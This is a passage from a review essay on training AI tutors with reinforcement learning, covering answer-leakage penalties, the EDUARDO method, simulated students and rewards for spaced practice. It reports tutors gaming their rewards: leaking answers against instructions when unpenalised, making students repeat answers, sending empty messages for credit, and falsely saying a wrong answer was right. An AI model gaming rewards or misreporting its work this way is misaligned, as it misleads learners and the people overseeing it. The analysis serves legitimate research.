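An example with invented numbers shows why they needed both parts. Suppose the tutor asks "What could you subtract from both sides first?" and the student model predicts a 60% chance of a correct response. If the tutor instead gives the pupil 3x = 15 and asks for 15 divided by 3, the chance rises to 98%. Training on predicted correctness alone would favour the second reply, even though the tutor has done most of the pupil's work. If the first reply scores 0.9 for quality and the second 0.3, and both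 parts count equally, the first reply scores higher overall, at 0.75 to the second's 0.64. The result depends heavily on how well the quality score detects a question that has become too easy.

Scarlatos and colleagues' score also looks only one response ahead, so it undervalues questions that help several turns later.

### Rewarding a whole tutoring conversation

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues reward the tutor only at the end of each conversation, which starts with a mathematics problem that has a single numerical answer. The tutor is Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model from Alibaba, and the student is Llama-3.1-8B, a model of similar size from Meta. Working alone, the student solves about a quarter of these problems and the tutor about two thirds, so the tutor sometimes has to teach a problem it can't solve.

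In about half of the conversations, the student starts by attempting a solution, and in the rest the tutor speaks first. They exchange up to 16 messages. The tutor is instructed not to reveal the answer, and the student is told to cooperate because it will be tested at the end. The student then writes eight full solutions to the same problem while it can still see the conversation, and r_sol is the share of these that are correct.

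A third model judges the tutoring. It checks the conversation twice for answer leakage and twice for manner, rejecting tutors who write long messages, do most of the talking or break off in the middle of a sentence. If all four checks accept the conversation, r_ped is 1. If any of them rejects it, r_ped is 0. The reward is

r = r_sol + (r_ped − 1)λ

If the judge rejects a conversation, λ is subtracted from its solving score; otherwise the score is unchanged. This penalty is similar to the one for answer leakage in the example with three tutors, except that the judge can also reject a conversation for its style.

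Suppose that after the tutor tells the student how to solve a problem, 0.9 of the student's solutions are correct, but the judge rejects the conversation. After the tutor gives hints, 0.6 are correct and the judge accepts. The rewards are

telling: 0.9 + (0 − 1)λ = 0.9 − λ

hinting: 0.6 + (1 − 1)λ = 0.6

Hinting earns a higher reward than telling only if λ is greater than 0.3. The training method runs eight conversations about each problem and compares their rewards. If the model tells the answer in four conversations and hints in the other four, then with λ at 0, telling earns 0.9 and hinting earns 0.6. The average is 0.75, so the update makes telling more likely. With λ at 0.5, telling earns 0.4 and hinting still earns 0.6. The average falls to 0.5, so the update makes hinting more likely.

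The threshold varies with the problem because hints help more with some than with others. Since r_sol lies between 0 and 1, any λ above 1 gives every accepted conversation a higher reward than any rejected one, even if the student still can't solve the problem. Raising λ further makes the difference between a useful hint and a useless one count for less. The method divides each reward's distance from the average by the spread of rewards in the group, and a bigger penalty widens that spread.

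Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues tested the trained tutors on 500 new problems and used a different model to judge leakage.

| Tutor | Rise in the student's solve rate (points) | Conversations with leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B before training | 11.3 | 29.3% |
| Trained to imitate accepted conversations | 8.9 | 36.0% |
| Trained on pairs of better and worse conversations | 16.4 | 35.6% |
| Reinforcement learning, λ = 0 | 36.2 | 89.5% |
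| λ = 0.5 | 30.9 | 25.1% |
| λ = 0.75 | 25.3 | 10.6% |
| λ = 1.0 | 24.7 | 18.4% |
| λ = 1.25 | 29.1 | 15.1% |
| λ = 1.5 | 21.2 | 5.4% |
| Judge's verdict only, without r_sol | 7.6 | 3.4% |
| LearnLM 2.0 Flash | 4.3 | 0.9% |
| GPT-4o | 33.1 | 35.2% |

With λ at 0, the solve rate rose by 36.2 points, but the tutor gave away the solution in 89.5% of conversations, even though its instructions forbade this. With λ at 1.5, the solve rate rose by 21.2 points and leakage fell to 5.4%. Most of the drop in leakage came between 0 and 0.5, where leakage fell by 64 points and the gain in solve rate shrank by about 5 points. The results for intermediate values of λ don't follow a smooth curve, so small differences between them may be due to chance.

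The results also support Google's doubts about prompting, since GPT-4o leaked answers in more than a third of conversations despite instructions to act as a tutor. Newer models may follow such instructions better. Training on fixed examples didn't help here, and both tutors trained this way leaked slightly more than the original model. An advantage of reinforcement learning is that the tutor learns from its own current conversations, including its own ways of giving too much away. A full training run at this scale also costs only about $400.

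Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues suggest that LearnLM may avoid leakage too strictly, because its students improved so little. That is possible, but the comparison isn't entirely fair, because tutors that state the answer get credit for whatever the student copies. The 36.2 points at λ = 0, in particular, are very weak evidence of teaching. Even when a tutor leaks little, the student can copy useful steps from the conversation without having learned them. Later work tried to remove this weakness by testing the student alone.

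The tutors got better at holding back answers, according to a separate benchmark. A model that scores tutoring replies rated the original tutor's guidance higher than a human teacher's in 37% of cases. For the tutor trained with λ at 1.25, the figure was 57%. But on the benchmark's test of correcting mistakes, the tutor scored 4% before training and 5% after. A tutor that can't correct a pupil's mistake may ask a sensible-sounding question about the wrong step.

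One of the paper's examples shows how this can go wrong. A student means to square a number on a calculator but presses the square root key and gets 9. The number was therefore 81, and the right answer is 81², or 6,561. A tutor trained with λ at 0.75 asks for 9², and the student answers 81. The tutor says that 81 is the correct answer, claims that it isn't giving the answer away, and asks for the answer again. The student repeats 81, and the tutor congratulates them. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues present this as good tutoring, and their bad example is another model's conversation about the same problem, which reaches 6,561 by telling. The r_sol part of the reward would be zero for the first conversation if the student kept to 81, but the tutor's manner alone evidently made it look like good teaching.

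The simulated student is also unusually cooperative. Unlike Pisan's scripted students, it isn't told to be impatient or to press for the solution, so low leakage here doesn't show that the tutor would withhold the answer from a pupil who badly wants to finish.

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues say their reward mirrors long-term learning. They base it on active teaching and on mastery learning, in which students must show that they can do one thing before going on to the next. They cite a 2014 study by Freeman and others, which found that active learning improves results in science, engineering and mathematics. They also cite Chi and Wylie's ICAP framework, also from 2014, which predicts that people learn more by constructing and discussing ideas than by passively receiving them. Neither Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues nor Pisan cites the Bjorks, though Pisan does cite Kapur on productive failure.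 The research on active learning gives good reason to have the student take part, but the Bjorks' research also gives reason to distrust scores taken as soon as practice ends, such as r_sol.

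## Training against simulated students who are tested alone

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues let their simulated student look back at the tutor's messages while it solved the problem again, so a tutor could raise the score by stating the answer. Macina and colleagues instead test the student on a new problem of the same kind and hide everything the tutor wrote. They call their training method EDUARDO and used it with the same settings on four open Qwen models with 4, 9, 14 and 27 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts).

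### How EDUARDO scores a lesson

The training problems come in 8,671 pairs. Gemini 3.1 Pro, a Google model, wrote a variant of each problem with new numbers or a new story but the same solution method. It then solved the variant without seeing the intended answer, and Macina and colleagues kept the variant only if the model's answer matched the intended one. In one pair, the tutored problem is to find the sum of the prime factors of 85,085, and the variant is to find the same sum for 34,034. The answers are 53 and 50, so a student who remembers only "53" gets the variant wrong.

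Before the lesson, the student attempts the variant 16 times. The student is Llama-3.1-8B, the same small model that Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues used, and it solves the problem about 34,034 in 3 of the 16 attempts. Because the tutor hasn't written anything before this pre-test, it can't raise its reward by making the student look weak at the start.

The tutor and student then discuss 85,085. The student can write up to 10 messages and the tutor up to 11. The tutor isn't given the answer and has to work it out in reasoning that the student never sees. The student is told that it will face a test and should cooperate.

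When the conversation ends, software replaces every tutor message with "(hidden)" and leaves the student's messages unchanged. The student then attempts the variant another 16 times with this record in view. If the tutor had written "subtract 7 from both sides to get 3x = 15" and the student had replied "ok, 5", the student would face 4x + 9 = 33 with only "ok, 5" to go on. A student who had written "I took 7 off both sides, then divided by 3" would have a usable method.

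The reward starts from the normalised learning gain:

gain = (after − before) / (1 − before)

Here "before" and "after" are the shares of correct attempts. If the student goes from 3 correct attempts out of 16 to 8, the gain is (0.5 − 0.1875) / (1 − 0.1875), or 0.385. This equals 5/13, because 13 attempts failed before the lesson and 5 fewer failed after it. The division lets a lesson on an easy problem score as high as a lesson on a hard one, even though the student has less room to improve. If the student does worse after the lesson, the gain is "after" minus "before", without the division.

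Finally, another model checks the conversation against two pass-or-fail tests, which Macina and colleagues call gates. The correctness gate fails a tutor that says something false, confirms a wrong step or leaves a student's error uncorrected. The leakage gate fails a tutor that states the answer before the student does, names the key method before the student has attempted anything, or leaves the student only arithmetic to do. If the conversation passes both gates, the tutor's reward is the student's gain, reduced if the tutor's messages or private reasoning ran too long. If it fails either, the reward is −0.2, however well the student did. In the example, the same improvement gives a reward of 0.385 if the conversation passes and −0.2 if it fails. Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had already tried a fixed penalty for rejected conversations, so the test of the student is the main new part.

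The leakage gate counts a question as telling if it contains the key step, as "What do you get when you factor out x?" does. By that standard, "What could you subtract from both sides first?" would probably fail if the tutor asked it before the pupil had tried anything, while "How would you start?" would pass. The tutor may name a method after an attempt, and it may demonstrate the idea on a different problem, so it can still give beginners the worked examples they need.

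Some of the other rules address ways of gaming the test. During development, Macina and colleagues saw tutors state the answer and ask the student to repeat it, which moved the answer into the part of the record that survives. They also saw tutors send messages with no content and get credit for whatever gain the student made alone. Under the final rules for the correctness gate, a tutor fails if it dictates the answer or never engages with the problem. The tutor in the calculator-key lesson, which congratulated the student on a wrong answer, would also fail.

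### The gain hardly depends on telling

To find out what each part of the method does, Macina and colleagues trained the 4-billion-parameter tutor once with the full method and once with each part removed in turn. They tested every version the same way, on variants and with the tutor's words hidden. They also had a scoring model compare single replies by each tutor with the reply a human teacher had given at the same point in a recorded conversation with a simulated student.

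| Version of the tutor | Gain on the variant | Conversations with leakage | Reply preferred to the teacher's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.25 | 31% | 78% |
| Trained without the gates | 0.23 | 61% | 65% |
| Trained without a variant problem | 0.23 | 47% | 56% |
| Trained without hiding the tutor's words | 0.24 | 13% (unreliable) | 65% |

When the student is tested alone on a new problem, telling the answer earns the tutor about the same reward as hinting. The gain is between 0.23 and 0.25 in every row, with a margin of error of about 0.04. If both earn about 0.24, neither is above the group's average, so the update favours neither. A failed gate, at −0.2, creates a difference in reward that the update can act on.

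Macina and colleagues trained each version only once, at one model size. The margins of error account for the choice of 494 test problems but not for variation between training runs, so another run of the full method might leak more or less than 31%. They also removed both gates together, so the correctness gate may account for some of the difference between 31% and 61%.

The 13% in the last row is a special case because 27% of that tutor's messages reached the student empty, and an empty message can't leak anything. The tutor often used up its token allowance on private reasoning, which also caused 40% of its conversations to end early for lack of space. The untrained model sent even more empty messages (70%), so its 17% leakage rate is weak evidence about whether the habit of giving away answers came from training or was there already.

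The gain also distinguishes poorly between other tutors. Students gained 0.21 with Gemini 3.1 Pro, which leaked answers in 5% of conversations, and 0.19 with the untrained 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, which leaked them in 98%, although a quarter of the Qwen conversations also ended early. Training the largest tutor raised the gain from 0.22 to 0.29 but left its leakage rate at 9%. Macina and colleagues call the simulated gain a weak instrument for ranking tutors and base their claims about teaching quality on other benchmarks.

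Much of the gain seems to come from the student's own attempts. Two tutors that gave the solution away in 83% and 93% of conversations still produced gains of 0.13 and 0.14. With any tutor, a student who has already written out one attempt has some working to build on. The main results don't include a student who writes notes alone for ten messages, which would be a useful comparison.

The variant can also be very similar to the tutored problem. For example, 85,085 is 5 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17, and 34,034 is 2 × 7 × 11 × 13 × 17, so a student who has written down the factors of the first number has four of the five factors of the second. Even so, the largest tutor's students gained 0.46 when tested on the tutored problem and 0.29 when tested on the variant. Part of what looks like learning on the original problem is just the answer in the student's notes, which Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' reward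 could not exclude.

### What training added and removed

Macina and colleagues then compared the largest tutor with its untrained version on TutorMoments, a benchmark that restarts real tutoring sessions with a different simulated student. A judge sorted everything the tutors did into 13 kinds of teaching move. Explaining fell from 18.5% of moves to 3.9%, and supplying answers fell from 15.5% to 2.2%, as one would expect given the leakage gate. Guiding questions rose from 23.2% to 41.4%, and requests that the student justify an answer rose from 9.0% to 21.8%.

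In one session, the student has to say which of two sequences is arithmetic. Katie's sequence goes up by 2 each time and Tom's doubles. The untrained tutor explains why Katie's is the arithmetic one and tells the student to check the answer. The trained tutor asks for the key difference between the sequences, and the student explains it.

The reward includes nothing about justification, and the gates leave other options open, such as hints and analogies. Macina and colleagues therefore describe the change as discovered through training. Their explanation is plausible, since a student who justifies an answer leaves reasoning in the record that it can reuse on the variant. But the tutor's prompt already came close to naming the behaviour when training started, because it included the claim that students remember what they "put into their own words far better than what they are told".

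Instructions alone also improved the scores. When Macina and colleagues told the models how TutorMoments would mark them, the untrained Qwen model's score for avoiding too much help rose from 0.52 to 0.81, and Claude Opus 4.8's rose from 0.67 to 0.97. The trained tutor scored 0.76 without the marking criteria and 0.86 with them. This test favours prompting, because few teachers would write a prompt that matched a benchmark's criteria. Still, the results suggest that the main advantage of training is that the tutor avoids giving too much help by default, and that strong models can do the same without special training.

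During training, the share of moves in which the tutor set independent work also fell to zero. Setting such work is the last step in fading help. The benefit appears over several problems, but an EDUARDO conversation covers only one. Every lesson also ends with a test that the student takes alone, whatever the tutor has done, so the tutor gets no reward for using messages to set more independent work.

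A longer episode could fix this in principle. The tutor would help with several problems in a row and receive its reward for the ones that the student later solved alone. The simulated student would have to behave consistently for much longer, which is difficult. Radmehr, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *To Align Long, Plan Short*, simulated students in a physics game and a pharmacy exercise, where a session can run to dozens of actions or more than a hundred. Simulated students that chose one action at a time drifted from the type of student they were supposed to represent. Planning several actions in advance kept them closer to real students' behaviour, but with only three real examples of each type to work from, they covered less of the range that real students show.

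### Why the 2025 tutor leaks more here

Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues had trained one of these tutors to avoid giving away the solution, but Macina and colleagues found that it did so in 83% of its conversations. In Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' own paper, the versions trained with a penalty gave it away in about 5% to 25%.

Most of this difference must come from the measurement, because the same untrained model behind the 2025 tutor went from 29% in the first paper to 93% in the second. The two papers gave their judges different rules. The 2025 rules prohibited a tutor from giving the full answer at the start, revealing all the key steps in one message or working through the whole solution without involving the student. They allowed the tutor to clarify parts in more detail if the student didn't understand. EDUARDO's rules also prohibit naming the method too early and asking a question that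 contains the key step. The papers also used different judging models, limits on conversation length and instructions for the student, so the stricter rules may not explain the whole difference.

By the later measure, the 2025 training reduced leakage only from 93% to 83%. That tutor seems to have learned to avoid what its own judge counted as leakage, while still doing many things that a stricter judge would count. The same could be true of EDUARDO. Macina and colleagues used a different model to judge the final tests, but it apparently applied the same definition of leakage as in training. A teacher who defined leakage differently might find a rate well above 9%. Leakage rates from different papers are therefore not comparable, and even a very low rate only means that a tutor rarely breaks one particular set of rules.

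### Notes instead of memory

The simulated student in these experiments doesn't remember its lessons. Training never changes it, and during the test all it has from the conversation is its own messages. Delaying the test by a year wouldn't change its score, apart from chance. Attempting the variant 16 times beforehand doesn't change the student either, whereas a person would probably learn something from those attempts.

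The Bjorks' theory is about how memory changes over time, but the simulated student has nothing like storage strength, and everything in its notes stays equally easy to find. If the tutor asks it to recall an earlier step, the step appears in the notes twice, but this doesn't strengthen any memory. Spacing can't help because there is no forgetting between sessions, and interleaving can't help because there is only one problem. A tutor might come across any of these methods during training, but it would not be rewarded for continuing to use them.

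The generation effect is only an apparent exception, because Macina and colleagues built it into the test. The tutor does better when the student produces the reasoning because the tutor's messages are hidden during the test, which amounts to assuming that a learner forgets everything it reads and keeps everything it writes. People are less extreme. Roediger and Karpicke's students still recalled 42% of a passage a week after only reading it, and Sweller and Cooper's algebra students learned a lot from solutions written by others. Training against this simulated student can't teach a tutor that reading a good explanation sometimes works.

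The simulation also fails to reproduce the part of the generation effect most relevant to tutoring. Slamecka and Graf's readers said the words aloud, much as a student can repeat a tutor's answer, but still remembered fewer of them than the people who had worked them out. EDUARDO's student gains about 0.24 whether it works out the solution or copies it, because the source of a line such as "3x = 15" makes no difference once the line appears in one of its messages.

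The tutors therefore withhold answers mainly because of the leakage gate, a rule that Macina and colleagues based on research on people. Their results show that developers can train a tutor to follow such a rule without making it worse at mathematics. But the tutor's success with this student isn't further evidence for the rule, since the student did equally well when the tutor broke it.

Some simulated students have a memory. *Simulating Students with Large Language Models* (Marquez-Carpintero, Lopez-Sellers and Cazorla, 2025) describes one called Agent4Edu, which first records what happens as separate facts, then moves a fact into short-term or long-term memory when something reinforces it. Practice could therefore strengthen this kind of student's memory. The designers would still decide by how much, as they do in simulators with a rule for forgetting, and a tutor trained on the student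 would learn to exploit that choice.

### How real pupils reply

A simulated student could still be useful for training if it reacted to tutors roughly as people do. In *Simulated Students in Tutoring Dialogues*, Scarlatos, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested whether simulated students do this, using about 1,900 chats between human tutors and middle-school pupils in the United Kingdom, each about a mathematics question on the learning platform Eedi. For each pupil reply, they had language models write their own version from the conversation so far and compared it with what the pupil actually said. One of the prompts they used was Dinucu-Jianu and colleagues' student prompt, with minimal changes.

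With that prompt, GPT-4.1 made the same mistake as the real pupil in about 2% of the cases where the pupil made one. Other prompting methods scored between 1% and 3%. Even a model that had read a summary of the pupil's behaviour in that conversation scored only 19%. Small models that Scarlatos and colleagues trained on real chats scored between 5% and 8%. These figures look worse than they are, because two real pupils given the same question often make different mistakes, and nobody knows how high a perfect simulator would score.

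More worryingly, the prompted models gave correct answers and asked for information too often, and too rarely just acknowledged what the tutor had said or wandered off the subject. Training on real chats brought the models much closer to real pupils in these respects, but they were still right too often and now hardly ever asked questions. EDUARDO's student is a weaker model that initially solves only about 28% of its problems, so it gives a tutor plenty of mistakes to deal with. Scarlatos and colleagues did not test whether a 12-year-old makes similar mistakes.

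Real pupils also write very little. Pupils' messages on Eedi average 4.1 words, and 62% have three words or fewer. When one tutor asked whether a pupil was happy to enter an answer, the pupil wrote "yes", while a prompted model's reply thanked the tutor and said which option it would choose. The chats average about 23 messages, roughly half of them from the pupil, so a typical pupil writes about 48 words in a lesson.

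If Macina and colleagues ran their test on such a pupil, only those 48 words would remain from the lesson. The pupil might have done the real work on paper or silently, and it would not count, while a pupil who copied out the tutor's explanation would look well prepared. EDUARDO's tutors learned to get written reasoning from a simulated student that cooperates and never leaves. With a pupil who types "7" and waits, they may have to ask for more than the pupil is willing to write.

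### Simulators built from real learners

In *StudentSim*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tried to make simulated students more realistic by modelling particular people. They built 60 simulators, one for each of 30 chess players, 15 learners of English and 15 mathematics students. They first trained a general model of learners in each subject on the pooled records of 100 or 200 people, because one person's records alone are too few to train a model. They then trained a copy on each person's own records.

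Each simulator received two scores. Behavioural fidelity measures how closely it matches what the person did without help, and guidance responsiveness measures how readily it moves to the correct answer after reading a tutor's advice.

| Chess simulator | Fidelity | Responsiveness |
|---|---|---|
| StudentSim | 0.51 | 0.91 |
| GPT-5.4 playing the part of the person | 0.23 | 0.72 |
| Maia2, a model that predicts human moves | 0.45 | 0.27 |

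In chess, StudentSim matched the player's actual move about half the time. GPT-5.4 could follow advice but was poor at making a given player's mistakes, while Maia2 was good at making them but could not read advice. Yang and colleagues then trained a chess tutor using rewards from a StudentSim simulator. Human experts rated this tutor more accurate, better at guiding and more personal than one trained with GPT-5.4 as the student.

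The fidelity scores are an improvement because they compare the simulator with a person's own choices. Responsiveness is harder to interpret. In chess and mathematics, a language model wrote the advice, and a chess engine or an answer key determined the response the simulator should switch to. The score doesn't compare the simulator with what the real player did after similar advice. A simulator that accepted every correction would get a perfect score, but few real learners would do that, so a simulator that scores 0.91 could be less lifelike than one that scores 0.72.

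A reward based on responsiveness also discourages a tutor from withholding answers when it should, because the easiest advice to follow names the right move. Switching to that move right after reading the advice is performance, in Soderstrom and Bjork's sense, and the player may not do any better in next week's game. The experts who preferred the tutor were judging its coaching, so their ratings can't show whether anyone's chess improved.

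### How much of this has reached real learners

Reviewers complained about unchecked simulations well before chatbots. Marquez-Carpintero and colleagues cite an earlier review which found that almost half of the studies of simulated learners between 2010 and 2019 reported no formal validation. The survey by Adak and colleagues, which covers work through the end of August 2026, lists five ways a simulated student can make a tutor look better than it is. EDUARDO appeared too late to be included in the survey, but the list is still useful for checking EDUARDO.

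| Hazard | What goes wrong | In EDUARDO |
|---|---|---|
| Fake confusion | The student acts out a misunderstanding and drops it too easily | Mostly avoided, because the student's mistakes are its own |
| Too much knowledge | The student can already do what the tutor seems to teach | Reduced by the pre-test |
| Profile leakage | A description of the student dictates its answers | Absent, because the student has no profile |
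| Circularity | Related models play the student, set the reward or judge the result | Partly present: the tutors and the training judge are all Qwen models, while Gemini models wrote the variants and judged the final tests |
| Unrealistic learning | The student responds to teaching differently from people | Present: it has perfect notes and no memory |

Macina and colleagues deal well with the first three hazards. The last one matters most for desirable difficulties, and making the student's messages sound more natural can't remove it. Adak and colleagues call the missing property interventional fidelity, meaning that a change in the tutor's behaviour changes the simulated student as it would a real one. They point out that a simulator may be good enough to rank exam questions by difficulty but useless for evaluating a tutor that teaches through questions.

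In their audit of 88 studies, some 77 evaluated teaching quality in some way, for instance by having judges rate the tutor's replies, but only ten measured human learning and only one, by Oreopoulos and others, measured transfer or delayed retention. Fifteen studies trained or optimised a tutor. Only one of these measured human learning, and it trained the tutor's choice of practice problems but not its replies. Fourteen studies used or built simulated students, and none of them measured human learning, including those that trained a tutor against the simulated students. The 88 studies aren't a representative sample of the field, and a paper that introduces a simulator or a benchmark may have no reason to test pupils.

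Researchers could repeat the ablation with real pupils, giving some the tutor trained with the gates and others the tutor trained without them, then testing everyone alone a few weeks later. The simulated student's results predict almost no difference, 0.25 against 0.23. If withholding answers works as the Bjorks' research suggests, the pupils whose tutor told them less should do clearly better, provided they knew enough to attempt the problems and got an explanation afterwards.

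## Rewards for the timing and difficulty of practice

A tutor can withhold an answer in a single message, but spacing practice takes more than one. Suppose a pupil solves 3x + 7 = 22 on Monday. This becomes spaced practice only if the tutor sets more equations later, perhaps on Thursday or in two weeks. Monday's conversation is the same either way, so training on a reward calculated that evening can't teach the tutor to come back to equations. Macina and colleagues' tutors stopped setting independent work for a similar reason. A tutor could return to a topic ten minutes later in the same conversation, but in Cepeda and colleagues' experiment the best gaps ranged from a day to several weeks.

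Spacing needs a policy that works over many sessions. The policy takes a record of what the learner has practised, when, and with what result, and chooses what the learner should do next. An ordinary chatbot is poorly suited to this because it responds only when the user asks something. In practice, a separate program usually picks the exercise, and the chatbot, if there is one, helps the learner with it. Researchers have trained such programs with reinforcement learning for more than two decades, but some of their rewards depend only on the difficulty of the next exercise, not its timing.

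### A reward for solving hard problems

Girard, Minn and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Learning of New Adaptive Instructional Policies using Logged Data*, propose a reward that they explicitly base on the Bjorks' desirable difficulties:

r = y × (a − a_min)

Here y is 1 if the student answers correctly and 0 if not, a is the difficulty of the exercise, and a_min is the difficulty of the easiest exercise available. The reward is zero if the student fails and otherwise increases with the difficulty of the exercise. The program should therefore look for the hardest exercise that the student has a good chance of solving.

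To put students and exercises on one scale, Girard and colleagues use the Rasch model, a standard tool in educational testing. It gives each student an ability x and each exercise a difficulty a, and the chance of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(a − x))

If an exercise's difficulty equals the student's ability, the chance of success is 50%. If the exercise is one unit easier, the chance is 73%. The expected reward is this chance multiplied by (a − a_min). For a student of ability 3, with the easiest exercise at 0, the expected rewards are as follows.

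| Difficulty of the exercise | Chance of success | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 0.88 |
| 2 | 73% | 1.46 |
| 2.56 | 61% | 1.56 |
| 3 | 50% | 1.50 |
| 4 | 27% | 1.08 |

The best exercise has a difficulty of about 2.56, and the student should solve it about 61% of the time, which seems a sensible level of challenge. For a student of ability 6, the best difficulty is about 4.69 and the chance of success is 79%. Maximizing the reward therefore gives the stronger student an easier exercise relative to ability.

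This follows from the algebra. At the best difficulty,

chance of success = 1 − 1 / (a − a_min)

so the target success rate depends on how far the exercise is from the bottom of the scale. Now suppose someone adds a very easy exercise, of difficulty −3, to the first student's collection. The student may never see it, but a_min falls from 0 to −3, the best difficulty drops from 2.56 to 1.69, and the target success rate rises from 61% to 79%. Nothing about the student has changed. Girard and colleagues used records from four sets of exercises, and with the easiest exercise in each as a_min, the formula would aim a student of ability 0 at a success rate of about 40%, 47%, 67% or 73%, depending on the set. A student whose ability only matched the easiest exercise would get problems to fail nearly four times out of five, which is a poor way to treat a beginner.

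No finding about memory shows that any of these percentages is the right one. Girard and colleagues also treat each student's ability as fixed, so their model includes neither learning nor forgetting, and a success earns the same reward whether the student last met the material a minute or a month ago. Since people are more likely to succeed at something they have just practised, the reward would if anything favour massed practice. In Soderstrom and Bjork's terms, it measures performance, and Girard and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't a direct measure of learning gains.

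They also never tried it on students. They took records of what existing tutoring software had assigned and reweighted them to estimate the reward a different policy would have earned. If the old software gave strong students hard exercises 10% of the time and the new policy would do so 30% of the time, each such record counts three times. On Pix, a French platform for digital skills, the best new policy raised the estimated reward by 38.9%, and on two other datasets the best gains were above 20%, though these gains are only as meaningful as the reward itself.

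The fourth dataset shows how an inaccurate model of the student can produce a poor policy. Girard and colleagues built a policy that would be ideal if the Rasch model were right, and the model predicted an average reward of 0.787 for it. The estimate from the reweighted records was 0.537, below the 0.641 of the software already in use. The model had apparently overestimated how often students would solve harder exercises.

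### Paying for a longer memory

Zhai, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Sustainable Learning in Online Education*, do include time in their reward. Their program chooses which English word a learner should study next, either a new one or one the learner has met before. It relies on a half-life model of memory, which Burr Settles and Brendan Meeder introduced for language learning in 2016:

chance of recall = 2^(−t / h)

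where t is the time since the learner last studied the word and h is its half-life. With a half-life of 4 days, the learner has an 84% chance of recalling the word after one day, 50% after four and 25% after eight. Studying the word brings the chance back to 100% and usually lengthens the half-life. The reward adds these two benefits together:

reward = (1 − chance of recall beforehand) + β × (half-life afterwards − half-life beforehand)

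Suppose β is 0.1 and the learner reviews the word after four days, which lengthens its half-life from 4 days to 7. The first part of the reward is 0.5 and the second is 0.3, for a total of 0.8. If the learner reviewed the word after one day, the first part would be only 0.16, because the learner would have forgotten so little. This reward is close to the Bjorks' theory, with the half-life partly serving as storage strength.

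Used alone, the first part gives a program the most reward for reteaching words that the learner has completely forgotten, so it provides little incentive to prevent forgetting. The second part corrects this by rewarding memories that last. Zhai and colleagues compared the full reward with a version that lacked the second part, using one simulated learner. After a week the full version had introduced fewer words (288 against 326), but by the end of the 28-day course it had covered more (781 against 691), because the other version had to use so much of the later weeks for reteaching forgotten words.

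Zhai and colleagues also allow for learners who give up, which is a problem for any delayed reward because a tutor can't teach people who have left. Reinforcement learning normally multiplies future rewards by a fixed discount, such as 0.99 per step. They replace it with the estimated chance that the learner will continue after each word. If that chance is 99% at every step, a reward 100 words ahead keeps 37% of its value, but if it is 95%, the reward keeps less than 1%. A program that makes learners likely to quit by setting too many hard words therefore loses most of the value of later rewards.

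The reward still doesn't account for the date of the test, though the best gap between reviews depends on it. Zhai and colleagues' formula would give a review the same reward whether the exam was next week or next year.

The half-lives come from a simulated learner, a neural network that Zhai and colleagues trained on records from MaiMemo, a Chinese vocabulary app. The full dataset contains over 23 million records from 33,700 people. The app had chosen these people's words at random, which makes it easier to separate the effect of a gap from the app's reasons for choosing that gap. But the app only asks learners whether they can recall a word, so someone who wrongly believes they know it is recorded as having recalled it.

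For the main comparison, Zhai and colleagues had 1,000 simulated learners study 1,000 words, with 150 words to learn or review each day. With the new program, 31.1% finished the course and the average exam score was 55.9%, compared with 11.2% and 22.4% for the strongest rival method. The exam was also simulated. The simulator used its own half-lives to calculate each learner's chance of recalling each word, then drew the answer at random with that probability. This was a second simulator, trained on different learners from the first but with the same design and forgetting formula. The scores include dropouts, so some of the gap comes from simulated learners staying longer. The results show that the program is good at raising retention under this model of memory, which has some support from real records. It is still unknown whether people would remember more words.

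### Forgetting in the middle of a conversation

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary Reinforcement Learning based AI tutor for Socratic Interdisciplinary Instruction*, try to get around the limits of a single conversation by speeding up forgetting. They train a chatbot tutor with a simulated student whose mastery of each concept is a number from 0 to 1. When the tutor explains a concept at a suitable level, mastery rises by a fixed share of what is left to learn. When the conversation leaves a concept alone, mastery decays:

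mastery after t steps = mastery now × e^(−t / S)

S is the stability of the student's memory, and t counts steps in the dialogue. If S is 20 and mastery of a concept starts at 0.8, it falls to 0.49 after ten steps in which the concept doesn't come up. According to Jiang and colleagues, this decay forces the tutor to learn spaced repetition.

Forgetting gives the tutor a reason to return to old concepts, but it doesn't reproduce the spacing effect, because S stays the same however often the student practises. For example, a student might start from 0 and close half of the remaining gap with each explanation. Two explanations in a row raise mastery to 0.5 and then 0.75, and ten steps later it has fallen to 0.45. If the tutor instead waits ten steps between the explanations, mastery falls from 0.5 to 0.30, rises to 0.65, and is 0.40 after another ten steps. With the same delay before the test,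 massed practice always leaves mastery higher in this simulator, because the student forgets during the gap and gets no benefit from it. In people the result is usually the reverse. A tutor trained here could learn to revisit a topic shortly before a test, which is useful, but it couldn't discover that forgetting a little makes the next practice more valuable.

Zhai and colleagues' simulator is better in this respect because its half-lives can grow by different amounts after different gaps, and learners' records determine those amounts. In Jiang and colleagues' simulator, the forgetting rule is entirely the designers' choice.

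Jiang and colleagues checked how realistic their simulated student sounds. Four education experts saw 100 sets of three replies, from a real pupil, the new simulator and an older simulator, and picked the most authentic reply in each set. They chose the real pupil 42.1% of the time and the new simulator 41.7%. This result is impressive, but it isn't evidence about how pupils forget. The paper doesn't report how often the trained tutor went back to earlier concepts, and it includes no delayed test and no human learners.

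### Earlier trials with students

*Where's the Reward?* (2019), by Shayan Doroudi, Vincent Aleven and Emma Brunskill, reviewed earlier attempts to sequence teaching with reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for Education* (2021), a survey of the wider field, still described practical improvements as something future work might bring.

*Effective Personalized AI Tutors via LLM-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Chung, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) extends Doroudi and colleagues' review to 31 comparisons, which tested various adaptive methods in science, mathematics and computing. The earliest of these to use reinforcement learning, by Beck and others in 2000, measured how long 97 sixth-graders took to practise arithmetic. Of the 31 comparisons, 14 found a statistically significant benefit, 12 found none, and the rest were mixed. Even the successes are often hard to interpret. Ten of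 the comparisons set the algorithm against nothing better than random choices, which is a weak test because teachers already know not to set problems in random order. Others combined new software with extra training for teachers.

### The Taipei trial

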